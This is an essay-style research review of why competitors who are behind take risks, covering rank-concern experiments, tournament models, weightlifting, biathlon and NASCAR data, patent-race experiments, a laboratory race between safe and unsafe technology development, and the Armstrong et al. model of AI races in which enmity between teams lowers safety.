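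The results may differ because a computer assigned the ranks in the gambling experiment, while rank in the imaginary contests depended on effort or skill. People may care about being first mainly when they feel they have earned it. Rank in a technology race also depends on effort or skill. But nobody in the imaginary contests had to live with the result, so people could easily claim they would risk last place for a chance of first.

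Caring about rank can also lead people to work harder instead of gambling. In *First-place loving and last-place loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2015), people did a real task and learned how they ranked. They increased their effort most after learning they were first or last. A company whose managers hate being second could also work harder, for example by assigning more staff to finish the safety test sooner.

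### Enjoying a lead over one rival

Dijk (2016), in *For whom does social comparison induce risk-taking?*, models comparisons with a single peer. People gain α for each euro they are ahead and lose β for each euro they are behind, so the size of the gap matters, unlike in a model where people care only about rank.

Suppose two people each bet an amount B on a coin toss, which pays 1.5B if they win and costs B if they lose. They finish level if they bet on the same side, but one finishes 2.5B ahead of the other if they bet on opposite sides. In the second case, comparing themselves with the other person adds an average of 1.25B(α − β) to each person's utility. Someone who enjoys being ahead more than they mind being behind (α > β) should therefore choose the opposite side and bet more.

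Dijk tested this with 138 participants in Amsterdam. In each of 12 rounds, they had €8 and could bet any part of it on these terms. Forty-eight bet alone. The other 90 could see the bets and results of the person next to them, and in four rounds they could choose the same side of the coin as that person or the opposite side.

People who bet alone staked €4.16 on average, compared with €5.59 for those with a neighbor. Most of the increase came from the 36 percent of paired participants who chose the opposite side from their neighbor more than half the time. They staked €6.30, about 50 percent more than people who bet alone. The 41 percent who mostly chose the same side staked €4.97, not significantly more than people who bet alone.

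The 36 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many people enjoy being ahead more than they mind being behind. With only four choices, 31 percent of people picking sides at random would choose the opposite side more than half the time. The choices do seem to be not entirely random, since they predict how much people bet. But participants chose their own groups, so those who chose opposite sides might have bet more even when alone. The link did remain after adjusting for gender and enjoyment of competition.

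Dijk mentions another explanation, which is that neighbors may care about their combined earnings. If they bet on opposite sides, one of them is certain to win, so a large bet might seem safer to them. Neighbors' bets were also very similar in size, so some people may have copied each other. The evidence that people bet more when they have a neighbor is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do.

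### Fear of dropping and hope of rising

People in these experiments seem to have gambled more from hope of rising than from fear of dropping. In the main experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, people in last place gambled most, and they could not drop any lower. In Dijk's experiment, the people who bet most were apparently those who enjoyed being ahead. Someone who fears dropping can often keep their place by not gambling, and most participants in the imaginary contests preferred not to gamble when they were second to last.

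That option disappears when rivals are moving up. Kuziemko and colleagues ran another version of their gambling experiment, with 12 groups of six, in which people kept their winnings and losses from one round to the next. People in fifth place gambled about as often as those in last place, and both gambled more than the rest. If the person in last place gambles and wins, someone in fifth who has played it safe may drop to last. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to fear of falling behind. The results roughly match the Nash equilibrium for people who care only about avoiding last place, in which the bottom two sometimes gamble and nobody else does.

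In some rounds, the person in last place couldn't catch the person in fifth, even by winning a gamble, if the fifth-place person played it safe. In those rounds, people near the bottom gambled no more than others. Linde and Sonnemans similarly found in 2012 that people took fewer risks when they could at best equal a peer's earnings than when they were sure to earn at least as much. Concern for rank, like the break-even effect, may therefore encourage risk-taking only while catching up is possible.

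Finance professionals are a better guide to how managers behave than students are. Dijk describes an experiment in which fund managers who were behind bought more assets with a small chance of a large gain, both when the best performers won a prize and when they only saw a ranking. In another experiment, finance professionals responded more strongly to seeing their rank than to a bonus. These results suggest that rank can encourage gambling even when no prize depends on it. But fund managers with good rankings usually attract more clients, so they may have learned to chase rank for the money and carried that habit into the experiment.

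## Prizes for the winner and the racer who is behind

Fund managers who try to rank highly because clients follow rankings are competing in a tournament. A tournament can lead a racer who is behind to gamble, even if it only wants the highest expected payoff.

### Why uncertainty helps the racer who is behind

Suppose two companies are competing for one prize, and the loser gets nothing. One of them is behind by an amount d, but luck will also affect how each of them does. If the difference in their luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the company behind wins with probability

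Φ(−d/σ)

where σ measures how widely that difference is spread, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 1 and σ = 1, the company has a 16 percent chance of winning. It might then switch to a plan that is no better on average but much less predictable, so that σ rises to 2. Its chance of winning goes up to 31 percent, and the leader's falls from 84 to 69 percent.

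The company that is behind gains from the less predictable plan because it earns the same whether it loses badly or narrowly. If each company earned money in proportion to its own result, the less predictable plan would be worth no more than the old one.

Doubling the spread helps a company most when it is moderately behind. It raises the company's chance of winning by 9 percentage points if the company is behind by 0.5, 15 points if by 1, 14 if by 2, 7 if by 3, and 2 if by 4. A company that is level has a 50 percent chance under either plan. If switching plans costs 5 percent of the prize, companies that are level or very far behind should keep the old plan, and those in between should switch.

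The leader wants σ to be small and can keep it small by copying the laggard. If both companies bet on the same untried design, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the leader will probably stay ahead. The leader may therefore take a gamble that it would not otherwise have taken. Nieken and Sliwka showed in 2010 that such a link between the racers' luck changes how much risk each takes.

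With more than two racers, even one that is level with the others can gain by making its own result more uncertain. Three level racers each have a 33 percent chance of winning, but if one doubles the spread of its possible results, its chance rises to 40 percent, because an average result is unlikely to beat both of the others. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, find that when several fund managers compete over multiple periods, they all start by taking the maximum risk, before any of them has fallen behind.

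Racers who gamble in this way can seem to love risk even when they are indifferent to it. *Essays on Strategic Risk Taking Under Competition* (Ostler, 2013) shows this for entrepreneurs, using a tournament model. Racers' beliefs about their chances also matter. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) finds that players who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than rational ones. One plausible reason is that they think they have a lead to protect.

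### Shortcuts that can spoil a win

A bet on an untried design might lose a company the race, but skipping a safety test can also make the prize itself worthless.

Suppose a company that is behind has a 20 percent chance of winning. A shortcut would raise that to 40 percent, but the company would lose the prize after 30 percent of its wins, perhaps because its product does serious damage and it has to withdraw it. It would then win and keep the prize 28 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, so it takes the shortcut. If the same shortcut would raise a leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent, the leader would win and keep the prize only 63 percent of the time, down from 80 percent, so it refuses.

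More generally, if a racer's chance of winning is p without the shortcut and q with it, the racer should take the shortcut when the share of wins it spoils is below 1 − p/q. That limit is 50 percent for this laggard and 11 percent for this leader. Since q can't exceed 100 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning without a shortcut should never take one that spoils more than 20 percent of its wins, however much time it saves. Premise 3 is therefore true for these two racers without any assumption about their psychology.

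The result depends on how much the loser gets. Suppose second place also earns a prize, and a disaster would wipe out whatever the laggard has earned and is equally likely whether the laggard wins or loses. The laggard should then refuse the shortcut if the second prize is worth more than about 21 percent of the first.

The laggard's calculation also leaves out the effect on its rival. If nobody collects the prize after a spoiled win, the shortcut raises the laggard's chance of collecting it by 8 percentage points and lowers the leader's by 20. The 12-point difference is the increase in the chance that nobody collects it.

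This can push a leader who would prefer to be careful into taking the shortcut too. Suppose the shortcut spoils only 20 percent of wins, and if both racers take it, their chances of finishing first return to 80 and 20 percent. The table shows how often each would win and keep the prize.

| Who takes the shortcut | Leader keeps the prize | Laggard keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 20% |
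| Only the laggard | 60% | 32% |
| Only the leader | 72% | 10% |
| Both | 64% | 16% |

The leader won't take the shortcut first, because 72 percent is less than 80. But the laggard will, and the leader then does better by following, since 64 percent is more than 60. The laggard ends up worse off than it started, but going back to being careful wouldn't help it. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to take the shortcut, although both would be better off if neither did. A leader may therefore be careless because the laggard has an incentive to take the shortcut.

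### A model of working too fast

Racers can often choose how much risk to take. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models actions that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss. One of its examples is a lawyer who works 80 to 100 hours a week to become a partner, then accidentally e-mails one client's secrets to another.

In their model, a racer's performance is

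y = p + s + ε

where p is the racer's starting position, s is the speed at which they work, and ε is the effect of their mistakes, which is never positive. The best performer gets the only prize. Working faster leads to larger mistakes on average, and these exactly cancel the benefit of the extra speed. Average performance is therefore the same at every speed, and a faster racer simply has a less predictable result. Each racer also has a natural pace, and working faster or slower than this is costly. A racer with no rivals would keep to the natural pace.

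Gürtler and colleagues find that when some racers start ahead of others, those behind always work faster than their natural pace. Those ahead may work faster or slower than theirs, because they might win just by avoiding mistakes. Racers who are behind speed up when more rivals share their position, and slow down as the gap to the leaders grows. If the gap is small, leaders also work faster when the race is closer or more crowded.

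A numerical version with two racers helps to explain these results. Suppose that both normally work at a speed of 1, at which mistakes cost them 1 on average, and that one of them speeds up while the other does not. These are the chances of winning for the racer who might speed up:

| Starting position | Speed 1 | Speed 1.1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ahead | 81.6% | 80.7% | 75.5% |
| Level | 50.0% | 52.2% | 59.6% |
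| 1 behind | 18.4% | 19.4% | 33.3% |
| 2 behind | 6.8% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Unlike in the bell-curve example, a racer who is level with a rival gains from taking more risk. Most mistakes are smaller than average and a few are very large, so a faster racer usually comes out ahead and occasionally does terribly. Many safety shortcuts probably follow this pattern, because skipping a test usually saves time and does no harm.

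The table also suggests that one of the model's results may apply only to small changes in speed. A small increase in speed helps most when the racers are level, which is why laggards in the model slow down as the gap grows. But doubling the speed helps most when the racer is 1 behind, because the extra speed can make up that distance. The paper's result assumes that the penalty for departing from the natural pace is large enough to keep racers close to it. If the only available shortcut is a large one, such as skipping a whole six-week test, a company that is some way behind may be the most tempted to take it.

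As in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, the risk in this model is private.

### Evidence from sport

Researchers often test these ideas on athletes, whose positions, prizes and choices are on record. Weightlifting is especially useful because lifters announce a weight before they attempt it. A heavier lift earns a higher score but is more likely to fail.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights each athlete announced at different ranks within the same competition. Lifters announced heavier weights when they were behind than when they were leading. The difference was largest in sixth place, shrank at lower ranks, and was no longer clear below seventeenth. This is roughly what we would expect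 if gambling helps most when a racer is moderately far behind.

Lifters announced at least 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, which is half of what they normally add between attempts. This estimate comes from methods that account for the effect of earlier lifts on rank, while simpler comparisons give 0.7 to 0.9 kg. The extra risk is modest either way, because each additional kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point.

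The medals seem to matter, because the largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, lifters announced about 1.2 kg more when the rival just above them was close and the one just below was far away. They announced about 1.2 kg less when the rival below was close and the one above was far away.

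In biathlon, athletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at five targets. Gürtler and colleagues studied 130 World Cup races between 2016 and 2022 in which athletes had to ski an extra 150 meters for every miss. Skiing fast just before shooting makes it harder to aim, so the researchers measured risk by how fast athletes skied the last stretch before the final round of shooting.

Athletes with one rival up to five seconds ahead skied this stretch about 0.2 standard deviations faster than those with nobody close in front. In the men's mass start at the 2017 world championships, that difference would be a little over half a second. Rivals close behind had less than a third of the effect of rivals close in front. Skiing one standard deviation faster led to about 6 percent more misses, so having one rival just ahead would raise misses by only about 1 percent.

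This extra speed may not all be a gamble. In the same 2017 race, skiing one standard deviation faster saved nearly 3 seconds. A 6 percent increase in misses would add about 0.04 misses, and each miss adds 20 to 25 seconds, so the average loss is about 1 second. On these figures, skiing faster saves time on average, unless it tires athletes for the final lap. Some of the response to a rival may therefore be extra effort. Some could also come from skiing in the rival's slipstream, but that would not explain why the effect was larger on the fourth lap than on the third.

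In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied crashes from 1990 to 2003 in NASCAR's Winston Cup, then the top American stock car series. Drivers crashed more often when many lower-ranked drivers were close enough to overtake them in the season's standings. This crowding from below had a larger effect on crashes than the chance to move up, and the effect was strongest when drivers' ranks changed little from race to race.

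Of all this evidence, the NASCAR finding comes closest to fear of falling behind. Biathletes seem to respond mainly to the hope of catching someone. Gürtler and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because athletes are more aware of a rival they can see in front of them. NASCAR standings also build up over a season, so drivers have more time to worry about who is gaining on them.

But drivers with rivals close behind might crash more because pressure makes them drive worse, not because they choose to take more risks. Genakos and Pagliero found that weightlifters in sixth place were at least 10 percent more likely to succeed than lifters in first place attempting the same weight, perhaps because leaders are under more pressure. Because lifters announce their weights, researchers can separate what they chose to attempt from how well they performed, which isn't possible with a count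 of crashes.

The stakes may also matter more than position. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski, 2012) found that accidents increased once NASCAR's season-ending playoff began, regardless of drivers' positions relative to the leaders of their groups. If being behind were the main cause, accidents should have increased mostly among drivers who were behind.

### Is it the prize?

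Some evidence does suggest that the prize itself affects risk-taking. Gürtler and colleagues found that biathletes took more risk when they could gain or lose more prize money by overtaking or being overtaken. Becker and Huselid found in 1992 that stock car drivers took more risks when the difference between the prizes for winning and losing was bigger.

Yet people also respond to rivals when there is no prize money, as in the amateur bench press competitions that Nishihata and Otani (2024) studied in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*. Lifters attempted heavier weights when under pressure from rivals ranked just above or below them. They were less likely to succeed when trying to overtake someone, and slightly more likely when defending their rank. Nishihata and Otani treat a lifter's current rank as a reference point, but a wish to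 rank highly would produce much the same behavior.

Risk-taking can also depend on who the rival is. In *Going for It on Fourth Down*, To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) studied nine seasons of the National Football League. A team has four attempts to move the ball ten yards. It usually kicks the ball away instead of using the last attempt, so that the other team starts further back. If it tries for the yards and fails, the other team gets the ball where it is. After adjusting for the score, the time left and other conditions, they estimated that teams took this risk 12.96 percent of the time against traditional rivals and 12.10 percent against other opponents. After a touchdown, a team can choose between a nearly certain extra point and a much less certain two. Teams tried for two 6.67 percent of the time against rivals and 4.86 percent against others.

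These differences are small, and they were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between teams and seasons. Trailing teams gambled more in the same data, but this was separate from the effect of rivalry.

The researchers then ran an experiment that held the prize constant. Students at the University of Arizona played a card game against someone posing as a fan of either Arizona State, a bitter rival, or Colorado, which is not a rival. Each round had 32 hidden cards. Thirty were worth 10 points each, and turning over either of the other two lost all the points from that round. The better player won an extra dollar. In the four rounds that counted, students turned over about 20 cards per round against the supposed Arizona State fan and 17 against the supposed Colorado fan.

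Stopping after 10 or 11 cards would have earned a student the most points on average. Both groups went well past that, though the researchers had rigged those rounds so that the losing cards came up only near the end, which probably encouraged students to keep going. In another experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants took no risk in the first rounds. People took less risk when there were fewer contestants, and when they no longer saw what each round's winner had done.

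The prize is therefore enough reason for a racer who is behind to gamble, but it doesn't explain all the risks people take in contests, because some of those risks don't improve the chance of winning.

### Laggards who give up

Other theories predict that a racer who is behind will stop trying. Drew Fudenberg and three other economists analyzed patent races in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). If a company with a small lead can always stay ahead, its rival drops out because any money it spent would be wasted. The leader can then slow down. The rival stays in the race only if it can leapfrog the leader, for example by making a lucky discovery or making progress that the leader is slow to notice.

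In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a race in which progress depends partly on luck, so the racer who is behind always has some chance of winning. That racer still makes less effort than the leader, and both make more effort as the gap closes.

These models are mainly about how much to spend and the earlier calculations are about which gambles to take, but the two can be combined. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 10. A company that is behind by 2, with σ at 1, has only a 2 percent chance of winning, so it should quit. If it can take a gamble that doubles σ, its chance rises to 16 percent, for an expected prize of 16, so it should stay in. At a gap of 4, even that gamble gives it only a 2 percent chance, so it should quit.

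A racer who is behind will therefore give up if it can't afford any gamble that is likely to close the gap. The weightlifters ranked below seventeenth, who announced weights no heavier than they would have in first place, may have been in this position. Nishihata and Otani also cite a 2011 study by Brown, which found that other competitors perform worse when a superstar who is likely to win takes part.

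A discouraged laggard could make a race safer. It has no reason to skip a test if skipping it won't win the race, and the leader has less reason to hurry. This suggests that a race may be most dangerous when the laggard is close enough to catch up by taking a shortcut.

### Laggards who become more cautious

A laggard might also stay in the race and take fewer risks. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that people and organizations under threat become rigid. They take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do. To and colleagues considered whether this effect, known as threat rigidity, would make people more cautious against a rival, but found that people became less cautious. The rivals in their studies, however, threatened people's pride, not their jobs or their company's existence.

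Falling back on habit can be safe or risky, depending on the habit. Rigid managers may insist on testing a product if their company routinely tests every one, but they may rush it out if the company has always released products quickly and fixed them later. If fewer people make the decision, the safety staff may also lose their say in it.

James March and Zur Shapira offered another explanation for caution in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992). In their model, decision-makers focus either on a target they hope to reach or on the point at which they would run out of resources. Those who focus on a target take more risk the further they are below it, while those who focus on survival take less risk the closer they are to running out. Prospect theory instead explains risk-taking over losses by diminishing sensitivity, and does not treat the point at which a company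 fails as special.

The formula for the laggard's chance shows why attention could matter so much. Suppose a company needs a result 1 better than it expects to reach its target, and will go bankrupt if the result is 2 worse than it expects. Doubling the spread of results from 1 to 2 raises its chance of reaching the target from 16 to 31 percent and its chance of bankruptcy from 2 to 16 percent. These increases are almost the same size, so whether managers want the gamble probably depends on whether they are thinking mainly about the target or about bankruptcy.

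Concern for survival makes managers cautious only if the company would survive by doing nothing. A start-up that will run out of money unless it wins has no safe option, so a gamble that a secure company would refuse can improve its chance of survival. If it needs a result one standard deviation better than expected to stay in business, doubling the spread of possible results raises that chance from 16 to 31 percent.

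## A laboratory race between safe and unsafe development

In an online experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han gave 338 people a choice between developing a technology quickly and developing it safely. They concluded that fear of falling behind helps to explain why players chose speed. The evidence for this is weak, and players who felt no fear could have behaved the same way.

### How the race worked

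Each participant played a company racing another company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round:

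| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. But it also carried the risk of a setback, which only affected players who won or tied and erased everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

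After each round, players saw both choices and how far each company had got. Before the race, they had also picked one of six coin flips, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, as a measure of their taste for risk.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han recorded two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' taste for risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their taste for risk, as measured by coin flips, did not predict their choices.

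The researchers then revised their model and added the 10 percent group. The revised model predicted a clearer difference at lower risk. Players in the new group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But they took part months after the other groups, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

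The rival's last choice was a better predictor. In the fullest regression, its coefficient is 0.607, so when a player had just chosen Safe and neither player was ahead, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

The estimated size of the response to the rival depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others, the rival's coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The player's own last choice matters more, with a coefficient of −0.62, so players tended to switch away from Unsafe after using it.

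Even if players did respond to their rivals, we don't know why. Someone whose rival has just played Unsafe may be about to fall behind, so copying the rival could be a sign of fear. It could also be retaliation or simple imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also copy each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which isn't a race. In that game, each player gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

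### Did being behind matter?

In the same regressions, the effect of a player's position on their next choice depends on what both players had just done. The table shows the effect of being one step further ahead, calculated by adding the relevant coefficients. A negative number means that players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, as the fear explanation predicts.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Not adjusting for first-round choice | Adjusting for first-round choice |
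|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Only the first row gives the fear explanation much support. With the adjustment, its p-value is 0.048, so chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 5 percent of the time. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the sign reverses, and players who were further ahead seem more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper doesn't test whether the effects in the lower rows differ from zero, but the effect of position depends significantly on the player's own last choice.

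Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the bottom two rows probably cover most of the decisions. A simpler regression, which estimates one effect of position for all four situations, gives +0.106 without the adjustment and +0.065 with it. Neither estimate is significant at the 5 percent level, and both are positive, while the fear explanation implies a negative effect. The paper also describes a plot in which players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the simpler regression doesn't confirm that as a general pattern.

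The effect in the first row is also fairly small. If a player who was level with the rival had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, being a full step ahead would lower that chance to about 43 percent. A player would have to be about two steps behind for position to matter as much as the rival's last choice. A player falls that far behind when the rival has chosen Unsafe four more times than the player has.

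Position is difficult to study here because it depends only on past choices. A player's lead is half the difference between the number of times the two players have chosen Unsafe, so a player is behind when the rival has chosen Unsafe more often. A player still retaliating for an Unsafe choice the rival made three rounds ago would therefore look like one who was afraid of falling behind.

The same problem could hide a real effect of fear. Players who are far ahead have usually chosen Unsafe many times, and may like doing so. This could explain the positive numbers in the table even if being behind does push people towards Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these results don't establish cause and effect and came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed. A p-value of 0.048 from one of several such regressions is weak evidence.

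### What a calculating player would do

Even if players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often, money could explain it, because leaders have more to lose. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each Unsafe choice adds almost 7 percentage points to the winner's chance of a setback. A leader who is certain to win, and has about 110 points at stake, therefore loses about 7 points on average to gain at most 1.4. A player who is certain to lose can make the same gain without risking anything. For a player who is behind but could still catch up, the prize is a further reason to choose Unsafe.

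The paper uses "fear of falling behind" to mean that Unsafe becomes attractive when it offers a chance to recover, and its conclusion might still be right in that sense. But the experiment doesn't show that players disliked losing or cared about rank, because a player who wanted only money would have had the same reason to take the risk.

But participants don't seem to have been very good at making money. The next table shows the average points a player would earn with some simple strategies.

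| Player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

At 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe would each do slightly better than two who always chose Safe, yet participants chose Safe 36 percent of the time. They chose Unsafe as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, even though two players who always chose Unsafe at 90 percent would lose almost everything. Confusion, imitation or a wish to win could each partly explain these choices.

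The existing data might help separate these explanations. At 90 percent, a player facing a rival who always plays Unsafe earns more than twice as much by finishing half a step behind as by tying. Players who wanted only money should therefore have stayed just behind such a rival, while those who cared about winning should have tried to catch up if the rival slowed down. The published regressions don't estimate the effect of position separately for this group. The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices in their own words, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

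### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Each player uses one of four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

From time to time, a player with strategy B compares it with another player's strategy A and switches with probability

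1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the average payoffs of the two strategies and β measures how strongly players respond to the difference. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random, at a rate μ.

When β is 2, players almost always switch to a strategy with a noticeably higher payoff. Always Unsafe dominates at 10 percent risk, and copying after an Unsafe start dominates at 60 percent. At 90 percent, copying after a Safe start dominates, and players almost never choose Unsafe. That strategy does well even against a player who always chooses Unsafe, because it stays half a step behind and avoids the setback. Always Safe never dominates, because a rival can beat it by playing Unsafe once and Safe for the rest of the race.

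The participants behaved quite differently. The model fits them best when μ is 0.05 and β is only 0.01. With these values, a player has a 62 percent chance of switching to a strategy that earns 50 points more and a 38 percent chance of switching to one that earns 50 points less, so payoffs have some influence but much of the behavior is random. Players who chose among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time at every level of risk. That is already within 14 percentage points of each group's average, so a reasonable fit to three groups is not strong evidence for the model.

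None of the four strategies takes account of a player's position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the two copying strategies as approximations of a more complicated rule that does, but the model can't show whether players followed such a rule. If anything, the model's fit suggests that fear of falling behind isn't needed to explain how often people chose Unsafe.

### Experiments on patent races

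Economists have run similar races for longer, although their players usually choose how much to invest, not how much danger to accept. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which followers make less effort than leaders. In the experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't have the predicted effect. Being behind therefore discouraged players less than the theory implies, but this doesn't mean that it spurred them on.

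A later experiment comes closer to separating motive from incentive. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. People invested most when their rivals were close, but the researchers found that this had little to do with a wish to beat them. They could explain it by assuming that people usually chose the options that paid more and sometimes made mistakes.

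Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, decided in advance who would start ahead, so position didn't depend on earlier choices, and varied how much two players earned when they were level. When that amount was lower, players who were behind invested less, especially if the race was likely to end soon. Someone who simply hated being behind would have had the same reason to catch up in every version, so these players seem to have responded to how much catching up would earn them.

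In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 94 people played 470 races with assigned starting positions and could invest 0, 1 or 2 points in each round. In the longer races, players invested an average of 1.65 points per round when they were level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Those who started ahead won or tied about 95 percent of the time. These results suggest that being behind discouraged players rather than driving them to invest more.

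How people react to being behind may depend on the type of prize. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared people who had made the same effort in the first half of a contest but ended up ahead or behind. When each half had its own prize, those who were behind tried harder than those who were ahead, which the researchers call a revenge effect. When a single large prize depended on both halves, being behind had an intimidating effect instead.

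### Separating fear from incentive

A better experiment would combine assigned positions with a choice between safety and speed, and would include a version in which being behind makes no financial difference. For example, a computer could randomly give a one-step head start to the player, the rival or neither, and the player would then choose between Safe and Unsafe five times. The computer would also set the rival's pace at random, so the rival would make no choices for the player to copy or punish. Both options would pay the same in each round, and a setback could hit anyone, whether they won or lost.

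In one version, the ranking would appear on the screen but have no effect on the prize. A player who always chose Safe would have a 50 percent chance of winning 100 points. Each Unsafe choice would add 5 percentage points to that chance and 6 to the risk of a setback that wiped out the prize. Expected winnings would be 50 points with no Unsafe choices, about 53 with three or four, and 52.5 with five. These odds would be the same for someone ahead or behind, so neither money nor a general taste for risk could explain a difference in their choices. If players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, that would be good evidence that position has a psychological effect.

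In another version, the prize would go to whoever finished with more steps, so players who were behind might also have a financial reason to gamble. If the difference in risk-taking between trailing and leading players were much larger in this version, the incentive would be the likely cause, although a prize for winning could also make people care more about rank.

The experiment would need further variations to identify fear itself. In one, some leaders could see their rival catching up while others kept a steady lead. If the threatened leaders chose Unsafe more often even when rank didn't affect their pay, they couldn't be motivated by hope of catching up, because they would already be ahead. To test for loss aversion, the researchers could hide the ranking and give players different targets that had no effect on their pay. They could also let the winner take some of the loser's fixed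 payment, to see how people respond when a rival's victory would harm them.

These comparisons would require many more people. Suppose a one-step gap has an effect of about 7 percentage points, as estimated in the first row of the earlier table. If each person made one choice, the researchers would need roughly 740 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would need fewer people if each made several choices, but each additional variation would increase the total.

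## Models of AI races in which a rival's success counts as a loss

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who took risks endangered only themselves, and the loser missed a prize but suffered no further harm. People who worry about AI races usually fear worse outcomes. A badly built AI might harm everyone, whoever built it, and even a well-built AI might be bad for the builder's rivals. Armstrong and colleagues included both possibilities in their 2013 model.

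### How enmity lowers safety

The model has n teams. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

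The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1, that equals the gap between the best and worst possible teams. If μ is 10, it is a tenth of that gap.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for a single level of safety that no team would want to depart from.

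Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected payoff of s, while a rival's win gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The team therefore gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

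and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, safety is only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, so its own care makes a difference less often, while cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

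These teams consider the disaster the worst possible outcome, or tied for worst when e is 1, and they mind it equally whether they or a rival causes it.

### What happens when teams know more

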